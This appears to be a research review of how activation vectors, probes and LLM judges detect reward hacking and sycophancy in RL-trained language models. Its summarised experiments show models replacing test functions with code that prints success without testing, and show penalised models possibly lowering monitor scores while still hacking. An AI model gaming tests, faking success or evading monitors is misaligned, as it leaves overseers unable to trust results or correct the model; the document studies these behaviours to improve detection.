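*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses fixed vectors and gives every checkpoint the same problems and candidate solutions, so any change in score must come from the model rather than from what it writes. Wu and Tang instead scored the answers each checkpoint wrote, and by the third phase those answers contained very different code. Their scores could therefore have risen even if the model's response to any given piece of code had stayed the same. That would not matter for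 spotting hacks, but it would mislead a developer who took the rise as a sign that the model was acquiring a general preference for shortcuts.

### Agreement with the hacking

In the runs with access to the tests, the average shortcut score rose substantially and closely followed the share of rollouts that hacked. For single rollouts, Wu and Tang report an AUROC of 0.970.

This is strong convergent evidence, because a vector made from sentences about ticket queues and surveys picked out Python programs that tampered with a test. The hacks scored higher, as expected from the meaning of the sentences. Such agreement is not guaranteed. In an experiment on sycophancy, a vector and a text judge disagreed after reinforcement learning. The figure is also close to the AUC of 0.99 that a probe trained on labeled hacks reached in *Steering RL Training*, though with a different model and dataset.

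An AUC of 0.970 still allows many false alarms when hacks are rare. If the scores of hacks and non-hacks followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught 90% of hacks would also flag about 8% of non-hacks. With 100 hacks among 10,000 rollouts, the developer would get 90 correct alarms and about 830 false ones. The vector would be much better at confirming that hacking had become common than at finding the first few cases.

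### Discriminant tests

Wu and Tang also scored rollouts on vectors for verbosity, formality and code style, which separated hacks from non-hacks with AUCs of only 51 to 57. So not every direction separates the two groups, and differences in length or formality are unlikely to explain the 97.0. But this is an easy check to pass, since there was little reason to expect a formality vector to detect tampering with tests.

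The deception and evaluation-awareness vectors make a harder test because they came from the same kind of sentences, in which a first-person speaker plans what to do. If the shortcut vector had separated hacks only because of something all these sentences share, the other two vectors should have separated them about as well, but they did not. The deception score rose modestly in both models, with considerable overlap between hacks and other rollouts. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed mostly flat in Llama.

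This is better discriminant evidence than the style controls, but it is hard to say how much better, because in the text Wu and Tang describe the overlap without giving an AUC for either concept. An AUC of 0.60 would contrast much more strongly with 0.970 than one of 0.85 would. They also report cosines between versions of the same vector but not between the three concepts. Without cosines between the concepts, nobody can fill in the matrix that Campbell and Fiske call for, even for this one method.

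Wu and Tang take the weaker scores to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as deliberate strategizing. This assumes that the deception vector is valid, but the experiment has no separate measure of deception to check it against. A function that prints "All tests passed." without running any tests is arguably deceptive. The low deception scores could mean that the models did not represent it as deception, or that the vector misses this form of deception.

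Either way, the choice of concept matters a great deal, and a developer would have to make it before knowing what the model will learn to do. Without any countermeasure, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of its answers to test problems, but a developer watching only the deception score would have seen a modest rise.

### Vocabulary and visible code

The shortcut sentences avoid programming but are otherwise close to reward hacking. All three published pairs describe a metric, an evaluator or a survey that someone could game. Those words appear on both sides of each pair, so most of their effect should cancel. But the shortcut sentences use "can" for what the speaker could do to get a good score, while the others use "should" for producing something proper or genuine. The vector may therefore reflect the difference between opportunity and duty as well as between cheating and honest work.

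The evaluation-awareness pairs give some evidence against an explanation based on vocabulary. Words about tests and judging appear mostly on one side of those pairs, so they don't cancel. If code about tests were enough to raise a score, the evaluation-awareness vector's score should have risen at least as much as the shortcut vector's, but it hardly rose in Llama.

A more serious alternative is that the AUC of 0.970 reflects visible differences in the code. In the third phase, a hack contains a test function that checks nothing, often with a printed success message, and an honest solution usually has no such function. When two groups of texts differ this plainly, many directions may separate them. The three style vectors did not separate them, but three is a small sample. Computing the AUC for a thousand random directions would show how unusual 0.970 is.

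*Steering RL Training* varied the name of the test function and included hacks that exploited three different loopholes, so that its probe could not succeed by spotting "run_tests" in an answer. Wu and Tang's vector came from sentences about surveys, so it can't have picked up that name. It could still respond to placeholder code or to an announcement of success, and they tested it on only one loophole.

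The rollouts from the first phase could help to settle this. In them, the model also replaces the test function, but with real test cases. A model that sees run_tests() mentioned in a prompt may write such a function because it thinks the task requires one. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking fell from about 79% to 21% when the prompt explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, which is some evidence that the model was confused about the function's purpose. But only one run in that comparison used the longer prompt. Qwen3-4B also almost never replaced the function before training, so confusion can't fully explain the hacking.

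The early attempts with real test cases should score lower than the later functions that only print a message if the shortcut vector measures shortcut-taking, and about the same if it responds to any test function. Correct solutions that also define run_tests(), which made up 14% of the trained models' answers in *Steering RL Training*, would allow a similar comparison.

### Which token the score comes from

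Wu and Tang scored each rollout for the AUC by projecting its activations onto the vector, but they do not specify which token's activations they used. For a later experiment, which uses the score as a training penalty, they say the score comes from "the prompt's last-token hidden states".

Taken literally, this would make the penalty useless. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the answer that follows. All the rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so they would have the same score. The penalty applies only to rollouts that score above their group's average, so it would apply to none of them.

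A score from the end of the prompt could still produce a high AUC if Wu and Tang pooled rollouts from different stages of training. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of rollouts from an early step, where 5% are hacks, and a late step, where 95% are hacks, and that every early rollout scores 1 and every late one scores 2. A random hack outscores a random non-hack when the hack comes from the late step and the non-hack from the early step, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They tie when both come from the same step, which has probability 0.095. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95, although the score cannot distinguish a hack from an honest answer at either step.

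Some evidence suggests that activations on the prompt change as a model learns to hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* swapped prompt activations between models and found that this could transfer hacking or reduce it. It also kept hack rates under 3% by penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the prompt alone. A score from the end of the prompt could therefore rise with the hack rate without distinguishing between two answers to the same problem.

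Pooling would also be a problem for scores from the answer, since any drift in those scores over training would help separate late hacks from earlier honest attempts. The style controls reduce this concern, because a general drift would probably have affected some of them too. Calculating the AUC separately for each training step, or among answers to the same problem, would remove the concern.

### Using the score to reduce hacking

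Wu and Tang then lowered the rewards of rollouts with high shortcut scores. In the more effective version, they multiplied the reward of each above-average rollout by

1 − α·σ(z)

where z is the rollout's distance above the group average in standard deviations, σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a successful hack with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. At α = 1, its 3.5 points shrink to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 points for an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. At α = 2, the reward becomes −1.6 and hacking no longer pays. The results for Phi-4-mini fit this arithmetic: its hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

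The table gives the share of answers to test problems that were hacks after training, with α = 2 for both penalties. "Removal while generating" means the researchers removed the shortcut component from the activations as the model wrote its training answers.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removal while generating | 72.3% | 64.8% |
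| Penalty subtracted from the reward | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Reward multiplied as above | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Training with the multiplied reward also restored much of the models' ability to solve problems. Phi-4-mini then solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems when it could not alter the tests, compared with 1.2% after training with no countermeasure and 15.2% after training without the loophole.

Given these results, the description of the token is unlikely to be literally correct. If all the answers to a problem had the same score, they would all have lost the same number of points, even if Wu and Tang had compared scores across problems. GRPO compares answers to the same problem with each other, so the penalty would have canceled out and could not have affected training. Yet subtracting it nearly halved Phi-4-mini's hack rate. Wu and Tang probably read the score at the end of the prompt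 and answer together, or somewhere else in the answer.

In that case, the penalty worked because hacks tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. This is further convergent evidence, and pooling across training steps cannot explain it, but it doesn't show why the hacks scored higher. A rule that penalized every test function without a real test in it would probably reduce hacking too, without involving any general concept of a shortcut.

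A penalty can work even when its monitor is inaccurate. In *Steering RL Training*, an LLM judge was right about only half of the rollouts during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalizing the answers it flagged gave some protection. A penalty based on the probe eliminated hacking, although the probe was only 80% accurate. Penalties from a monitor that used the correct labels, but with 10% deliberately flipped, left an average hack rate of 15%. If a less accurate monitor can work better than a more accurate one, a score's success as a penalty is weak evidence of what it measures.

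Using a score as a penalty may also make the score less accurate, because the model can then get more reward by lowering the score while still hacking. In the *Steering RL Training* runs that ended in hacking despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, though there were too few runs to establish why. Wu and Tang's AUC of 97.0 comes from training without the penalty. The hacks that remained after training with the penalty may be the ones that the vector scores low.

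A second vector made from labeled hacks, like the one Meek and colleagues built, would help identify what the shortcut vector measures. Researchers could calculate the cosine between the two vectors and test both on answers where the visible code doesn't match the intent.

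## Vectors taken from a model's own reward-hacking transcripts

A vector made from labeled hacks depends partly on which passages researchers count as hacking and what they compare them with. This complicates using it as the standard for judging a vector made from written sentences, though it seems a natural choice because the model really did cheat. Meek and colleagues faced this problem with their 42 hacked transcripts. A vector made only from the passages where their model planned a hack would partly have measured how close the model was to its next action.

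### Hack sentences and decline sentences

The model was Qwen3.5-27B, which reasons in text before it acts. It was given broken test files that required two different outputs for the same input, and the instructions prohibited editing them. One way to cheat was to add a hidden counter that made the function return a different value on each call.

Meek and colleagues had the LLM judge label segments that showed hacking and also segments in which the model declined to hack, either by committing to submit an honest solution that would fail or by rejecting a trick as cheating. The judge's F1 score of 0.784 covers only the hacking label. Both kinds of segment came from transcripts that ended in a hack, so the model went on to hack after each of these declines.

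They made a vector for each label by comparing its segments with the rest of the reasoning in the same transcript:

v_hack = average over transcripts of [mean(hack segments) − mean(all other segments)]

v_decline = average over transcripts of [mean(decline segments) − mean(all other segments)]

Comparing segments within a transcript cancels the effects of the particular programming problem. They then scaled both vectors to length 1, subtracted the decline vector from the hack vector, and scaled the result to length 1. The final vector, u, points toward hacking and away from declining.

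All 24 transcripts that Meek and colleagues used for this step ended in a hack, but the judge labeled no segment as hacking in five of them. Either the judge missed the relevant sentences or the model hacked without stating a plan, and a vector made from stated plans may not detect an unstated one.

### Closeness to the next action

The vectors for hacking and declining had a cosine of 0.35, although one might expect a negative cosine because the decisions are opposites. Meek and colleagues point out that both kinds of segment mark a decision and tend to come late in the reasoning, shortly before the model edits a file, runs a command or submits.

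The subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common. If a and b both have length 1, their difference is perpendicular to their sum:

(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|² = 1 − 1 = 0

Moving an activation along the shared direction, s, therefore leaves its score on u unchanged. With a cosine of 0.35, the two original vectors work out as

v_hack = 0.82s + 0.57u

v_decline = 0.82s − 0.57u

where s also has length 1. A shift along s would raise the score on the hack vector about 1.4 times as much as an equal shift along u. For two unrelated vectors, the weights on s and u would be equal.

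To test their explanation, Meek and colleagues made a separate vector for closeness to action. They took long stretches of reasoning that contained no hacking or declining, averaged the activations 20 to 60 tokens before the end, and subtracted the average of those more than 200 tokens before the end. They matched the two groups of tokens for distance from the start so that the vector would not just track how long the model had been reasoning. On other transcripts, the vector separated late tokens from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a classifier that used only a token's position.

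This action vector had a cosine of 0.63 with s and −0.24 with u. Its cosines with the two original vectors follow from the equations above:

- with v_hack: 0.82 × 0.63 − 0.57 × 0.24 ≈ 0.38
- with v_decline: 0.82 × 0.63 + 0.57 × 0.24 ≈ 0.65

A developer who used the hack vector alone would see the score rise when the model was about to take an ordinary action, such as running a test. Subtracting the decline vector reduces this problem but overcorrects, because declining is more closely tied to finishing than hacking is. The judge's definition of a decline probably contributed to this, since it includes committing to submit.

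The action vector accounts for only about 40% of the squared length of s (0.63²), so the two labels must share other things. One may be the thought of cheating. A sentence that rejects a trick as cheating still refers to the trick, as does a sentence that adopts it, so the subtraction would remove that shared content. There is weak evidence for this from the J-lens, a technique that lists the words most closely associated with a direction. For s, they include "anyway", "hopefully", "fake" and "workaround". The vector u may therefore be better at distinguishing hacking from declining than at showing that the model is thinking about a hack.

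The list for u itself includes "trick", "disguised", "sinister" and "cunning". Nobody had asked Qwen to play a villain, so melodramatic associations can arise without melodramatic prompts.

### A written specification and an optimized vector

Meek and colleagues also wrote a specification of nine principles against reward hacking, which forbid tricks such as hard-coding expected outputs and require the model to report impossible tests. They describe two ways to turn the specification into a vector. The first averages the model's activations as it reads the specification, which gives a written-prompt vector. The second takes the activations from sentences where the model invokes the principles while reasoning about a task, and subtracts those from the rest of its reasoning.

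The paper reports results only for the model's references, so it doesn't compare the two, though a comparison would be direct evidence on whether written text can stand in for a model's own reasoning. It also gives no cosines between the specification vector and u. It comes closest to testing convergent validity when it reports that segments in which the model declined to hack scored higher on the specification vector than hacking segments did.

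The references are on-policy, but the model was instructed to cite the relevant principles before writing code, and it did so in 141 of 146 transcripts. The specification vector is therefore more like a persona vector than a vector taken from unprompted behavior.

A third set of vectors came from optimization. The researchers started from a random direction and adjusted it until steering with it made the model less likely to write its recorded hacking sentences and more likely to write one of six sentences they had composed, such as "I should not cheat here." Before optimizing, they had a judge discard sentences in which the model only considered a hack, which left 108 examples from 13 transcripts. The optimized vectors depend on both the model's real behavior and text the researchers wrote.

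The table shows one setting for each method, with 60 runs per figure. The last column is for the same problems with correct tests.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| u subtracted | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Specification vector added | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Optimized vector added | 0% | 92% | 82% |

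All the steering methods nearly eliminated hacking, but 60 runs are too few to rank them. The hacking rate with the specification vector was 3% (90% confidence interval 1% to 10%).

These similar effects are weak evidence that the vectors measure the same thing, because many directions can evidently produce the same behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes optimized vectors that made a model treat a meaningless codename as a known concept. These vectors had very low cosines with the difference in means for the same concept, and vectors optimized from different random starting points had low cosines with each other. Meek and colleagues' optimized vectors also had no recognizable meaning under the J-lens.

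Even the effect of u has two possible explanations. Because u has a negative cosine with the action vector, subtracting u pushes the model toward finishing as well as toward honesty. Some of the extra honest submissions may occur because the model stops sooner and submits what it has. Steering with only the part of u that is perpendicular to the action vector would help separate these effects.

### Transfer to prose and fiction

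If u reflects a general tendency to game a metric, it should also work outside programming. Meek and colleagues tried the vectors on 309 requests, mostly for writing, that state an exploitable grading rule, such as a count of keywords. Without steering, the model exploited the rule in 42% of its answers. Subtracting u reduced this to 28%, and adding the specification vector reduced it to 27%. The optimized vector from the coding tasks reduced it to 23%, but 11% of the model's answers were then empty, cut off or repetitive. New optimized vectors, trained toward sentences that didn't mention submitting code, reduced the rate to between 6% and 12%.

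The coding vectors transferred to this domain, but with much smaller effects. The researchers had to choose new steering strengths because activations in this domain were distributed differently. For u, they raised the strength from 4 in the coding table to 24. A developer monitoring both kinds of task would probably also need a separate alarm threshold for each.

They also steered with u while the model wrote short stories in which honesty would cost the main character something. In one, a man's stereo breaks just after the warranty ends, he mails it back to the manufacturer, and an agent asks whether it worked before he shipped it. Across six such plots, characters lied in 33% of stories without steering, 56% with strong steering toward hacking and 27% with equally strong steering away from it. But the effect varied by plot. Steering toward hacking raised the rate of lying in the stereo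 story from 45% to 90%, while steering away from hacking raised it in a story about a job interview from 70% to 90%.

A fictional character's lie is not reward hacking, so a high score on one means either that the model's representations of hacking and lying overlap, as those of validity and plausibility seem to, or that u includes something broader, such as a general tendency toward trickery. Either is a problem of discriminant validity for a developer who wants to know whether a model is hacking its tests, because the score could also rise when the model is writing a crime novel.

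### Attempts, successes and the source of the text

The choice of label can matter even more than the choice of contrast. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding transcripts from Qwen3-8B and labeled each in two ways. One label marked any attempted shortcut, such as deleting a test. The other marked only shortcuts where the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

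Separate detectors were trained on attempted and successful shortcuts, then compared on problems where the model could edit the tests. One detector, which used averaged and final-token activations, was trained on successes and recognized new ones with an AUC of 0.987. Its AUC for attempts was 0.303, meaning it usually scored a shortcut below honest work on the same problem. The same type of detector trained on attempts reached 0.962 for attempts. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in the test set had succeeded. If the training data were similar, the success-trained detector learned from data in which most shortcuts had the same label as honest solutions. The mismatch was much smaller when the model could edit only its solution.

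The shortcuts in these transcripts were also prompted. The system prompts allowed them, and where the tests were editable, the prompts made passing the model's only goal. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 transcripts. Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on transcripts without permission to take shortcuts, and the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the detectors were not just responding to the permission.

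In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one version of a model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions, then gave both the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues note that the "behavior" labels identify which version wrote a text. They don't show whether that text contains a hack, so a classifier could succeed by picking up any lasting difference between the two versions, even in answers without one.

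*Steering RL Training* trained its probe on answers written by models that had already learned to hack, but recorded the activations from the original, untrained model while that model read the answers. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to detect successful hacks, with its threshold set to flag 5% of other answers.

In training, that threshold must have produced a false-alarm rate of about 20%, four times the intended level. None of the runs that used the probe as a penalty contained more than three hacks among about 51,000 answers, so nearly all the mistakes behind the probe's 80% accuracy were false alarms. Monitor accuracy fell in runs that ended in hacking, but that figure combines this probe with an LLM judge, so it does not show how far the probe's own accuracy fell.

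### Comparison with reading the code

Even a valid detector is of little use if a simpler check works just as well. For example, a model might hack an arithmetic task by copying a wrong but rewarded number from the prompt. A one-line program can catch every case by comparing the model's answer with that number, so a probe with an AUC of 0.99 would add nothing.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much activations add beyond a text-based detector for less trivial hacks. The text-based detector is a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the finished files, including code structure and use of the example inputs and outputs. They calculated the AUC separately for each of 239 problems and averaged them, so differences between problems could not inflate the scores.

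| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Both combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Overall, the activations did no better than the simple file features. They did worse when the model could tamper with the tests, which leaves obvious traces, and better when it had to hide the shortcut in its solution. Combining the two reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.3% to 0.3%, so each detector captured some information that the other missed. The comparison may slightly favor the file features, because the judge that assigned the labels also saw an analysis of the code's structure.

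Another advantage of the activation detector is that it works before the model finishes its final turn, with an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through. The detector scores each token and averages the eight highest scores, and it did better than detectors that used averaged or final-token activations (0.987 against 0.974). Meek and colleagues likewise found that the highest recent score on u predicted a hacking edit better than the average did. A monitor that averages over a whole response, as is usual with persona vectors, may therefore dilute a brief but important signal.

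Although the detector was trained on real hacks, its AUC fell to 0.634 on a different set of programming tasks. An alternative that weighted tokens differently reached 0.917 on those tasks, even though the two AUCs had differed by only 0.005 on the original tasks.

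## A sycophancy vector and a text judge that disagreed after reinforcement learning

Wu and Tang's shortcut score rose as their models learned to hack, but a vector does not always agree with another measure after reinforcement learning. For a Stanford reinforcement learning course project, a student trained a model against an LLM judge's sycophancy score and also measured sycophancy with a persona vector. On the same answers, the judge's score fell and the vector's score rose. The project covers one model, one trait and a handful of training runs, and its effects are small, but it is useful because it applies two common ways of measuring a trait to identical text.

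### Training against the judge

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the questions came from OpenBookQA, a set of school science problems. The student cut each one down to the right answer and one wrong answer, and began every prompt with the user claiming to be pretty sure of the wrong one. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and finish with a letter. One reward counted only whether the letter was correct (1 or 0). The other also subtracted a penalty:

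reward = correct − s/100

Here s is GPT-4.1-mini's score for how far the answer deferred to the user's belief. A score of 0 meant that the answer ignored the belief or argued directly against it, 50 that it acknowledged the belief but argued for its own conclusion, and 100 that it gave in. The student wrote this rubric because nearly all these short explanations scored close to zero on a general one that looked for flattery and validation.

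The vector came from the usual persona-vector procedure, with five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 open-ended questions on subjects such as diet and social media. Two of the five instructions to be sycophantic called for praise or flattery as well as agreement, and the other three called for agreeing with users or pleasing them. The table shows how each trained model differed from the untrained one on 200 held-out questions.

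| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's score | Vector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| With the judge's penalty, first run | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| With the judge's penalty, second run | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 |

The vector's scores for the untrained model's answers had a standard deviation of 2.22, so the two rises amount to about 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a random answer from the trained model would outscore a random answer from the untrained one about 54% of the time in the first run and 53% in the second. The student could detect these small shifts (p < 0.001 and p = 0.01) by comparing the two models' answers to the same question, which removes the variation between questions. But these p-values do not account for chance differences between training runs, and there were only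 two runs with the penalty and one without.

The penalty also had a modest effect on the judge's score. Rewarding correctness alone had already lowered that score by 2.97 points, so the penalty accounts for roughly another 1.5 points in one run and 4.5 in the other. There is therefore better evidence that the vector's score missed a fall in deference than that it moved in the wrong direction. When the student added the vector's score to the reward as a second penalty, the two measures still disagreed.

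### Two models reading the same text

To find out whether the rise came from new text or from a change in how the model processed text, the student had the untrained model read the answers from the first penalized run. Its score for them was 0.32 higher than for its own answers, compared with a rise of 0.29 when the trained model did the reading:

0.29 = 0.32 (effect of the new text) − 0.03 (effect of the new reader)

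Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the text. This is evidence against the most alarming interpretation, that the model had learned to write answers that didn't look sycophantic while its activations still revealed sycophancy. The vector worked as a second text classifier, and a developer could have gotten almost the same reading from the old checkpoint.

The rise also appeared at all five layers the student tested and was larger in later ones. The difference between layers may mean little, because activations usually get larger with depth and the student compared unscaled scores.

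### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The model may have lowered its sycophancy score through only superficial changes to its answers. The judge supplied part of the reward, so the judge's score on held-out questions is not independent evidence about deference. Most of the drop in score came from answers that moved from the middle of the range to below 5, while the group of answers near 100 remained. The rubric gives a middling score to an answer that acknowledges the user's view before disagreeing, so training may have removed many of these polite acknowledgments while leaving most of the outright capitulation.

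The wording of a judge's rubric can also affect what a model learns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized these values.

The model's final letters are some evidence in the judge's favor. Each question has only two options and the user always picks the wrong one, so an incorrect letter means the model sided with the user. Correct answers rose by 5 and 8 points, so it did this less often. However, the user was also wrong in every training question, so the model could have learned to choose whichever option the user didn't. It would then look less sycophantic on this test but would also reject the user's answer when the user was right.

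Another possibility is that the vector responds to style. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made sycophancy vectors for three open models from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in the final letter, so differences in tone could not have shaped the vectors. When they used the vectors to score the models' training data, the highest-scoring datasets tended to be subjective, with cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", and the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Cheerful text might really teach a model to be sycophantic, but Yang and colleagues did not train models on those datasets alone to find out.

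Other evidence suggests that prompted sycophancy involves more than tone. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers in steps to make them either more or less sycophantic, producing seven levels. An LLM judge's score rose steeply across the levels, while politeness, hedging, sentiment and length changed only modestly. Still, a modest change in tone could move a vector's score by 0.13 standard deviations.

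The judge and the vector may also measure different parts of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made separate vectors for agreeing with a user's false claim and for praising the user. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was below 0.2 at every layer. Steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed no other measured behavior by more than about 1 point.

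Two of the student's instructions asked for praise as well as agreement, so the resulting vector probably mixes the two. Suppose that it is 0.71a + 0.71p, where a is a direction for agreement and p is a perpendicular direction for praise. If training lowers the agreement component of the answers by 0.5 and raises the praise component by 0.9, the score changes by

0.71 × (−0.5) + 0.71 × 0.9 ≈ +0.28

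A judge that rates only deference to a belief would detect the fall in agreement but not the rise in praise. However, the general rubric detected almost no flattery in these answers, which weakens this explanation. Any increase in praise would have to be slight, perhaps no more than an occasional warmer phrase.

Text-based measures of sycophancy can disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive versions of the same models. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version of Tülu 3, the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer under pressure fell by 5.2 points, its agreement with users' stated opinions rose by 8.7 points, and its tendency to flatter people who asked for personal advice hardly changed.

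### Why the steering test did not prevent this

The vector passed a steering test before training began. Adding twice the vector to the model's activations raised a judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 on 20 held-out questions, and the answers remained coherent. The same vector failed to track a drop in deference, even though most researchers would take the steering result as strong validation.

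A steering test shows how a large change along the vector affects the output, but a developer monitoring training has to infer what caused a small change in the score. Before training, the standard deviation of scores across answers was already eight to ten times the size of the later shifts. The steering test does not show what caused that variation, so it cannot show whether sycophancy caused the shifts.

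A vector that mixes agreement and praise can easily pass a steering test because adding it increases both. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one trait. In monitoring, however, a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

The gap also appears with other vectors. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison of detection and steering at ten depths in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, steering worked best either at the same point as detection or closer to the plain difference in means.

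### A third measure

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a measure of behavior that uses neither the vector nor the judge. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a false agreement only if the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. Applied to the student's models, this would mean asking each question with and without the user's claim and calculating

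yielding rate = questions right without the claim but wrong with it / questions right without the claim

A program can count this from the letters. The test should also include questions where the user is right, to catch a model that has learned to contradict users regardless of what they say.

Flattery needs a separate measure, preferably ratings from people. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire with 877 participants who read chatbot conversations. Their ratings formed three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) with correlations of 0.27 to 0.62, so people also distinguish a chatbot that agrees too readily from one that flatters. Rehani and colleagues tested the final scale on chatbots instructed to be agreeable or challenging, so it may work less well on sycophancy that arises without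 instructions.

The explanations lead to different predictions for the penalized models:

| Explanation | Yielding rate | Flattery, as rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| The model satisfied the judge superficially | Unchanged or higher | No clear prediction |
| The vector responds to style | Lower | Unchanged |
| Each measures a part of sycophancy | Lower | Higher |

Two hundred questions would probably be too few. If the yielding rate were about 20%, sampling error alone would be almost 3 percentage points, close to the size of the effects being measured. More training runs would help at least as much as more questions.

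### Trait scores in models trained to give advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, also used trait vectors after reinforcement learning. They compared 13 ways of training Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to answer people who ask for personal advice online. In several of these, the reward was a judge model's rating of each reply's quality. They then had the starting model read every trained model's replies and projected its activations onto seven trait vectors, including one for sycophancy. Because the same model read all the replies, only a difference in the text could change these scores, as in the student's check.

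Training a model to imitate human replies from Reddit raised its impoliteness score by 2.4 standard deviations and its apathy score by 2.1. The models trained with reinforcement learning, or on model-written replies chosen to match the approach of a human reply, stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting model on all seven traits. The 0.13 shift in the student's first penalized run would fall well inside that range.

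Yet these models behaved differently from the starting model. The most successful one was trained first on the selected replies and then with reinforcement learning. It pushed back constructively on about 54% of the posts where a judge thought the writer needed to be challenged, compared with 16% for the starting model. On a separate sycophancy test, its average rating for emotional validation fell from 4.36 to 3.57 on a five-point scale. A developer who watched only the trait scores could have concluded that little had changed.

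The sycophancy vector detected this change poorly. It distinguished replies without pushback from replies with it at an AUROC of only 0.57, whereas the impoliteness vector, made by the same procedure, detected contemptuous replies at 0.98. The difference may be partly because pushback is not simply the opposite of sycophancy. Using the sycophancy vector to steer the starting model away from sycophancy also had little effect, raising warranted pushback from 16% to 20%. Steering with a vector made from trained models' replies with and without pushback raised it to 39%. However, Kumar and colleagues did not match the steering strengths, and they tested on some of the posts they had used to make the second vector.

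Which model read the replies also mattered more here than in the student's project. For a model trained only on selected replies, Kumar and colleagues measured the Assistant Axis, a direction for how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. When the starting model read the trained model's replies, the score was only 0.06 standard deviations below its score for its own replies. When the trained model read those same replies, the score was about 0.63 lower than when the starting model read them. Training may have changed the model's character or only caused the activation drift that can affect any fixed vector. Either way, a developer who has each checkpoint read its own answers could see a large change that is not in the text.

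Kumar and colleagues also found that judge models and people disagreed. Two judge models rated the most successful model's advice 0.36 points less harmful than the starting model's on a seven-point scale. But 159 people with experience of giving advice compared the two models and rated the most successful model's advice 0.21 points more harmful. Adding a second LLM judge would not have revealed this disagreement, because only one of the two judges had supplied the reward and the other was not used in training.

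## Prompted trait vectors compared with the changes made by fine-tuning

If training moves a model's average activation a distance m at an angle θ to a trait vector of length 1, the trait score changes by m·cos θ. When θ is close to 90°, even a large move hardly affects the score. Researchers can check for this by subtracting the model's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterward, then calculating the cosine between that difference and a vector made by prompting for the same trait.

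Most of these comparisons use emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025 after models they had trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice in ordinary conversations. Other groups have since produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and legal advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses one explanation, the persona selection model. According to this model, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. If that is right, fine-tuning on bad advice and prompting for an evil character should move the language model in similar directions.

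### Seven traits in four models

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on seven datasets, four of which they used to calibrate their monitor. Their vectors were for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. To measure misbehavior, they had each checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would ask for if it had one wish. GPT-4o graded each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers scored below 30 (at least five if all 72 were usable).

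The calibrated monitor ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. It was mainly a substitute for behavioral testing that uses fewer resources, and it gave little advance warning. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehavior in 16, earlier in four and later in four.

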